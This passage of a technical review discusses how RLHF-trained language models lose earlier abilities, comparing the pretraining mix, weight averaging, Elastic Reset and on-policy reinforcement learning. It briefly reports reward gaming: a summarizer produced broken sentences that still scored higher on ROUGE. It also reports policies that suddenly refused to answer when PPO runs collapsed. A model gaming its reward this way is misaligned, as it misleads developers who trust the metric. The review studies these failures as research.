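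No published experiment appears to have compared repetition or truncation in PPO-trained models with and without the pretraining mix. The closest comparison is a summarisation study by Paulus and colleagues, which used a different reinforcement learning method and mixed in human summaries instead of general text. When they trained on ROUGE alone, the most common readability problem was short, broken-off sentences near the end of a summary. One summary of a motor-racing story included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races" and ended in a string of full stops separated by single words. It still scored higher on ROUGE than the other models' summaries of the same story.

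The summary from the mixed objective had complete sentences, though it wrongly described a driver as someone's teammate. Judging by the nominal weights, 0.9984 for the reward loss and 0.0016 for the likelihood loss, this difference took very little next-token training. The readability ratings average five people's scores for each of 100 articles, so they are more reliable than a single sample. They show that a next-token loss can prevent broken sentences when it trains the model on examples of the task.

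The choice of reward also mattered. When Paulus and colleagues rewarded matching word pairs instead of the longest matching sequence, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. The researchers dealt with this by changing the reward.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a more distant parallel, a method in which a language model learns partly from its own written evaluations. During training, the model got worse at following the instructions for writing these evaluations, and in every run the score eventually collapsed to zero. Extra losses that kept the evaluations close to those of the initial model prevented the collapse. This allowed longer training, but the final results improved little, so stopping early worked nearly as well. Unlike the pretraining mix, these losses tied the model to its earlier behaviour on the task itself.

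There is also reason to doubt that pretraining text would cure repetition. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models trained only to predict text already loop, and the mix trains the policy on the same objective and data. In an example from the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 was given a definition of "serendipity" and asked to use the word in a sentence. It wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request, while PPO-ptx answered properly. The paper shows no plain PPO answer to that prompt, so the improvement could have come entirely from supervised fine-tuning and the reward.

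The pretraining data may contribute to repetition. *Repetition In Repetition Out* found that models can repeat themselves over ten times as much as their training text does, and that training on instructions and answers with little repetition may reduce the problem. Web pages contain menus, lists and boilerplate, so a random sample of them could encourage repetition, while good demonstrations would discourage it. Removing highly repetitive passages from the mix would be an easy precaution, although ordinary text also contains useful repetition.

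Zheng and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 even for models trained with PPO-max, whose recipe includes a pretraining loss. They applied the same penalty to the SFT models, so it may have been only a precaution.

Researchers trying to reduce repetition have usually trained against it directly. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Korean and English models, adds a loss to PPO that lowers the probability of repeated phrases. According to the report, this worked with little extra overhead. Kutalev and Markoff collected looping responses from their own models, some of which continued until the context ran out, and paired each with a clean response to the same prompt. They trained an SFT model to prefer the clean responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

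*One Byte, One Token* (2026) used DPO in a similar way on a 27-billion-parameter model. A response counted as bad if it reached the length limit, if at least 10% of its eight-token runs were repeats, or if it repeated whole sentences at least twice. Training on 4,460 pairs reduced the share of bad responses from 11.9% to 7.7%. Over the same training, accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average response grew from 1,198 tokens to 3,681. The treatment for repetition damaged an existing ability, so a developer who adds the pretraining mix to restore benchmark scores should count loops and unfinished responses separately.

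## Other ways to preserve earlier abilities, and present practice

Mixing in pretraining data requires access to that data, and it doubled InstructGPT's training time. Two alternatives avoid both problems. Weight averaging blends the finished policy with the SFT model after training, and Elastic Reset periodically moves the policy back toward its earlier weights during training.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
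|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mix | Pretraining text | Extra computation in every update |
| Weight averaging | The weights from before and after RLHF | Testing several blends |
| Elastic Reset | The starting weights and a running average | A temporary drop in performance after each reset |

### Averaging the weights

A policy has the same architecture as the SFT model it started from, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Averaging combines them as

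$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share taken from the model after RLHF. If a weight is 0.50 in the SFT model and 0.60 in the RLHF model, it becomes 0.52 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The blend needs no further training, so a developer can make several from one run and keep the best.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this mainly on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. In most experiments they used rejection sampling instead of PPO. For each of 2,048 prompts, the policy generated 32 responses, the reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring one. They then repeated the process with the updated policy. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while scores on common-sense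 questions rose at first and then fell.

The researchers compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on changes to the weights or the output probabilities. Every method preserved more of the earlier abilities but lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more than nearly all the others.

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with replaying pretraining data, which is the closest test of averaging against the pretraining mix. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suspect that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. It had at most four times the 400 million tokens in the alignment data, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data. InstructGPT's mix was also a small sample, yet it recovered most of the few-shot translation loss, so coverage may not fully explain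 the result. The replay experiment used rejection sampling. With PPO, Lin and colleagues compared averaging only with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaging again gave the better trade-off.

Some layers benefit more from averaging than others. When the researchers averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. Their explanation is that early layers handle features, such as the meanings of words, that many tasks share. Two models may have learned different useful features there, and a blend can draw on both. They therefore developed a version that chooses a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, this version gave small gains throughout:

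| Measure | Original | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common-sense accuracy | 66.34% | 66.55% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. In their formula, this gives the RLHF model only a 20% share of the blend. A share that small probably won't always keep the full benefit of RLHF, so developers should test several values on their own model.

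Averaging also does not prevent the PPO run itself from failing. In some of Lin and colleagues' runs, the policy suddenly refused to answer or began replying in incomplete sentences. Responses became shorter on average, which suggests that the policy was ending them early rather than hitting the length limit. The reward also dropped suddenly, whereas it kept rising in the pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues documented. The value model's loss jumped before or during the collapse. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward.

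The researchers responded by tuning the settings and restarting failed runs. To restart a run, they went back to the policy from three iterations before the collapse, reinitialised the value model and trained it for one iteration before updating the policy again. The restarted runs reached a much higher reward, but they still tended to collapse after another 10 to 20 iterations.

### Resetting the policy during training

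Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, maintain a running average of the policy's weights. The method works as follows:

1. After each ordinary update, move the average slightly towards the current policy: $\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$.
2. At fixed intervals, replace the policy with the average.
3. Replace the average with the starting model and continue training. Leave the value model as it is.

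The policy returns to the average because going all the way back to the starting model could lose much of what it had learned.

The most informative test was translating French to German through English. One small model translated French into English, and a second translated the English into German. The researchers trained the first model with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and rewarded it for helping the second produce the right German. This reward did not require good English, so the researchers could measure forgetting directly by scoring the English translations.

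One comparison added the model's original French-to-English training loss, which makes it a small-scale version of the pretraining mix. The scores are BLEU averages over five runs:

| Training | German (new task) | English (earlier ability) |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With original training loss | 32.2 | 35.2 |
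| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Adding the original training loss recovered 84% of the drop in English score but reduced the improvement in German by about 40%. Elastic Reset recovered all of the English score and reduced the German improvement by about an eighth. The KL penalty barely helped. However, the added loss trained the model on the same ability that the researchers measured. General pretraining text covers each ability less directly, so the result may overstate how well mixing in pretraining data would work for a chat model.

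It is unclear why the resets worked so well. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.99 and reset the policy every 23,000 steps. By the printed formula, the starting model's share of the average falls below 0.01% within about 920 steps. Each reset would therefore return the policy to an average of its recent versions, far from the starting model. Much of the benefit may have come from averaging out noise in the latest updates.

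The evidence for Elastic Reset is weaker with PPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and measured forgetting by its perplexity on real reviews. Ordinary PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.596 and a perplexity of 33.45, compared with 0.611 and 33.32 for Elastic Reset. Both differences are within the reported margins of error. The test did not include a pretraining loss. It also provides little evidence about repetition, because Welleck and colleagues greatly reduced the loops in their model's output with barely any change in its perplexity on human-written text.

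Lin and colleagues tested a moving-average method based on this work, but it did worse than simply averaging the final policy with the SFT model.

### Why training on the policy's own text may forget less

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written, while supervised fine-tuning typically uses examples from people or other models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much the two kinds of training make a model forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. As these models improved at the new task, their other scores hardly changed. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance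 on the new task but lost much more of their earlier ability, especially when the new task was mathematics.

For example, suppose a question's correct answer can be phrased in two ways, and the starting model gives one phrasing a probability of 0.30, the other 0.02 and wrong answers 0.68. Reinforcement learning that rewards both phrasings equally can remove the wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in the same proportion, at about 0.94 and 0.06. The new policy is then always right, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 1.14 nats. If every supervised example uses the rarer phrasing, the model learns to use only that one. It is also always right, but its divergence is 3.91 nats.

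Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of change predicts forgetting. They trained a small image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models, it explained 71%. They then constructed the correct set of digit labels closest to the classifier's existing predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting seems to depend more on the final model than on the algorithm used to train it.

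Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much its performance fell on the other tasks, harder mathematics and safety tests. GRPO improved the target task with no noticeable drop elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning's gains on the target task came with drops on the others.

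They attribute the difference to on-policy data. Removing a KL penalty of 0.05 hardly affected the results, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models also forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning when they generated new training responses at the start of each epoch. Responses generated only once, by the starting model, did not reduce forgetting enough.

This is compatible with the finding that KL divergence predicts forgetting. A model can stay close to its starting point without a penalty if its training data keeps it there. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found the same contrast in alignment measures. Supervised fine-tuning on new tasks shifted them by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers shifted them much less.

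### Whether InstructGPT contradicts these findings

InstructGPT also learned from its own responses, yet plain PPO lowered several of its benchmark scores substantially. The supervised fine-tuning before PPO may have caused the damage. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that this stage causes much of the loss that people blame on reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and then taught it mathematics in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, while GRPO applied directly to the pretrained model left it almost unchanged.

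That explains only part of InstructGPT's losses. In few-shot tests of the largest models, the SFT baseline shows about a fifth of plain PPO's drop from GPT-3 on SQuADv2, about a third on translation and none on DROP. PPO started from a model with much less supervised fine-tuning than that baseline, so that model had probably lost even less. The argument fits two other results better. On zero-shot DROP, the baseline shows about four-fifths of the loss, and on HellaSwag it scored lower than plain PPO.

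The type of reward is a more promising explanation. When a program marks answers right or wrong, GRPO stops learning from a question once every response in the group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. A learned reward model gives different scores even to equally correct answers, so the policy's style can keep changing. InstructGPT's reward also covered many kinds of requests, whereas the newer studies trained each model on one narrow task.

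Lin and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their rejection sampling used the policy's own recent responses and a learned reward, and the model still forgot a great deal, so on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting. But their model, prompts and algorithm also differed from those in the newer studies, so the reward may not be the only cause.

Training length probably matters too, but it is hard to compare across studies. InstructGPT generated about eight responses per prompt during training, and its scores fell further in longer runs even with the pretraining mix. Chen and colleagues trained for only two epochs, but GRPO samples several responses to each prompt in each epoch, so their models may not have trained on fewer responses per prompt.

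One InstructGPT result is still hard to reconcile with the KL finding. Raising the KL coefficient to 2.0 should have kept the policy very close to the reference model, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover. This may be partly because the two KL measures run in opposite directions. Shenfeld and colleagues average over the starting model's responses, so their measure is more sensitive than RLHF's penalty to behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

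### What replay changes in theory

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed a simple model of learning in which replaying old data has different effects on supervised and reinforcement learning. The model has one old behaviour and one new one. Let $q$ be the share of its outputs that show the old behaviour. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the loss from supervised training on new examples alone is

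$$\log\frac{1}{1-q} + \text{constant}$$

This is lowest at $q = 0$, so the best solution abandons the old behaviour completely, however well the model had learned it. If a share $s$ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, the loss becomes

$$-s\log q - (1-s)\log(1-q) + \text{constant}$$

and the minimum moves to $q = s$. With 20% old examples, the best model shows the old behaviour 20% of the time. Replay has changed the solution that training aims for.

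For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the analysis assumes a target that already contains a share $m$ of the old behaviour. The quantity to minimise is

$$q\log\frac{q}{m} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-m}$$

which is lowest at $q = m$ without any replay. But training uses small batches, and a rare behaviour may be missing from many of them. The updates then look as if only the new behaviour existed. Replay puts old examples back into the batches and reweights them so that the average gradient stays the same. It makes training more reliable without changing its target.

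The proofs also cover behaviours that overlap. The main results allow two overlapping bell curves of the same shape, and extensions cover larger mixtures and some other distributions. The analysis assumes that the model has already learned the old behaviour, and shows that learning the new one barely distorts it if the two are far enough apart.

The assumption about the target matters most for RLHF. Suppose the SFT model shows the old and new behaviours equally often, and the reward model scores the new one 0.1 points higher. At a KL coefficient of 0.02, the best policy shows the old behaviour in only about one in 149 responses. The target still includes the old behaviour, but a developer would consider it almost lost. A batch of 64 responses would have about a 65% chance of containing no examples of it. Replay of this kind could make those examples appear more regularly, but the best policy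 would still produce the old behaviour less than 1% of the time.

Unlike this kind of replay, InstructGPT's pretraining mix adds a separate next-token loss and does not reweight the passages to keep the average gradient unchanged, so it changes which policy is best. The theory therefore does not imply that the mix is useless in reinforcement learning. The mix can also train abilities, such as translation, that the training prompts leave out.

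### Likelihood losses in newer systems

Noukhovitch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the pretraining loss was less common than the KL penalty because it can require a lot of computation and developers have to keep the pretraining data. Newer systems also add a likelihood loss to reinforcement learning, but often on different text and for a different reason.

*VAPO* (2025) modifies PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The method adds a next-token loss, with a weight of 0.1, on the policy's own correct answers. This loss raises the probability of every token in a correct answer, including those the value model gives a negative advantage. The full method scored 60 on a mathematics test, compared with 54 without this loss.

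This loss needs no extra data, but it can directly protect only what appears in the policy's correct answers to the training prompts. If a correct answer repeats itself, the loss reinforces the repetition too. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) says the loss is meant to make better use of correct samples. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) says it also helps keep the text fluent. VAPO's six-point gain is in mathematics, so it is not evidence of better fluency. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), VAPO also uses a KL penalty, which could itself help keep the text fluent.

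*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports mixed results from an attempt to reproduce VAPO. A 4-billion-parameter model improved quickly but stalled after about 200 steps, as its entropy fell too fast. A simpler version, which kept only VAPO's way of adjusting $\lambda$ to response length, did better. VAPO's likelihood loss could reduce entropy by making the policy surer of answers it already gives, but the two versions differed in several ways, so this loss may not have been responsible.

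Other systems combine reinforcement learning with demonstrations. The method of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, uses GRPO and adjusts the balance during training:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\mu$ rises when the reinforcement learning signal becomes noisier and falls when the supervised signal does, whereas InstructGPT's coefficient was fixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 67.2% on a mathematics competition, against 63.4% for the best earlier hybrid method. Hu and colleagues caution that their formula may not give the best balance when the reward is systematically wrong, as a learned reward model can be. The score measures only the new skill, so it does not show whether the model kept its earlier ones.

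At each step, Bansal and colleagues calculated one GRPO update and one supervised update on demonstrations, using separate optimisers, and applied the average of the two. The model kept its general benchmark scores about as well as with GRPO alone, whereas every method with a separate supervised stage lost 5 to 8 points. It was also the most likely of the models trained on one demonstration per problem to find a correct answer within 32 attempts, but it did worse on a single attempt than GRPO or supervised training alone. The researchers think reinforcement learning reduced forgetting by anchoring the model. Averaging also halves each supervised update, which could have helped too.

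Some developers mix old and new data without adding a loss to reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes combining long-context pretraining text with examples of agent tasks, instruction following and reasoning. The developers start using this mixture when they extend the model's context length, and they do not draw a firm line between mid-training and post-training. The mixture exposes the model to ordinary text while it learns new skills, without InstructGPT's change to the PPO objective.

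We can't tell from a handful of published methods how common the original mix is today. Many developers also no longer use PPO, the algorithm OpenAI designed it for. Lin and colleagues noted that nearly all the latest open models on a popular leaderboard used rejection sampling or DPO. Most of the newer reasoning experiments described here use GRPO. Developers could add a pretraining loss to any of these methods, but when a company does not publish its training objective, outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.
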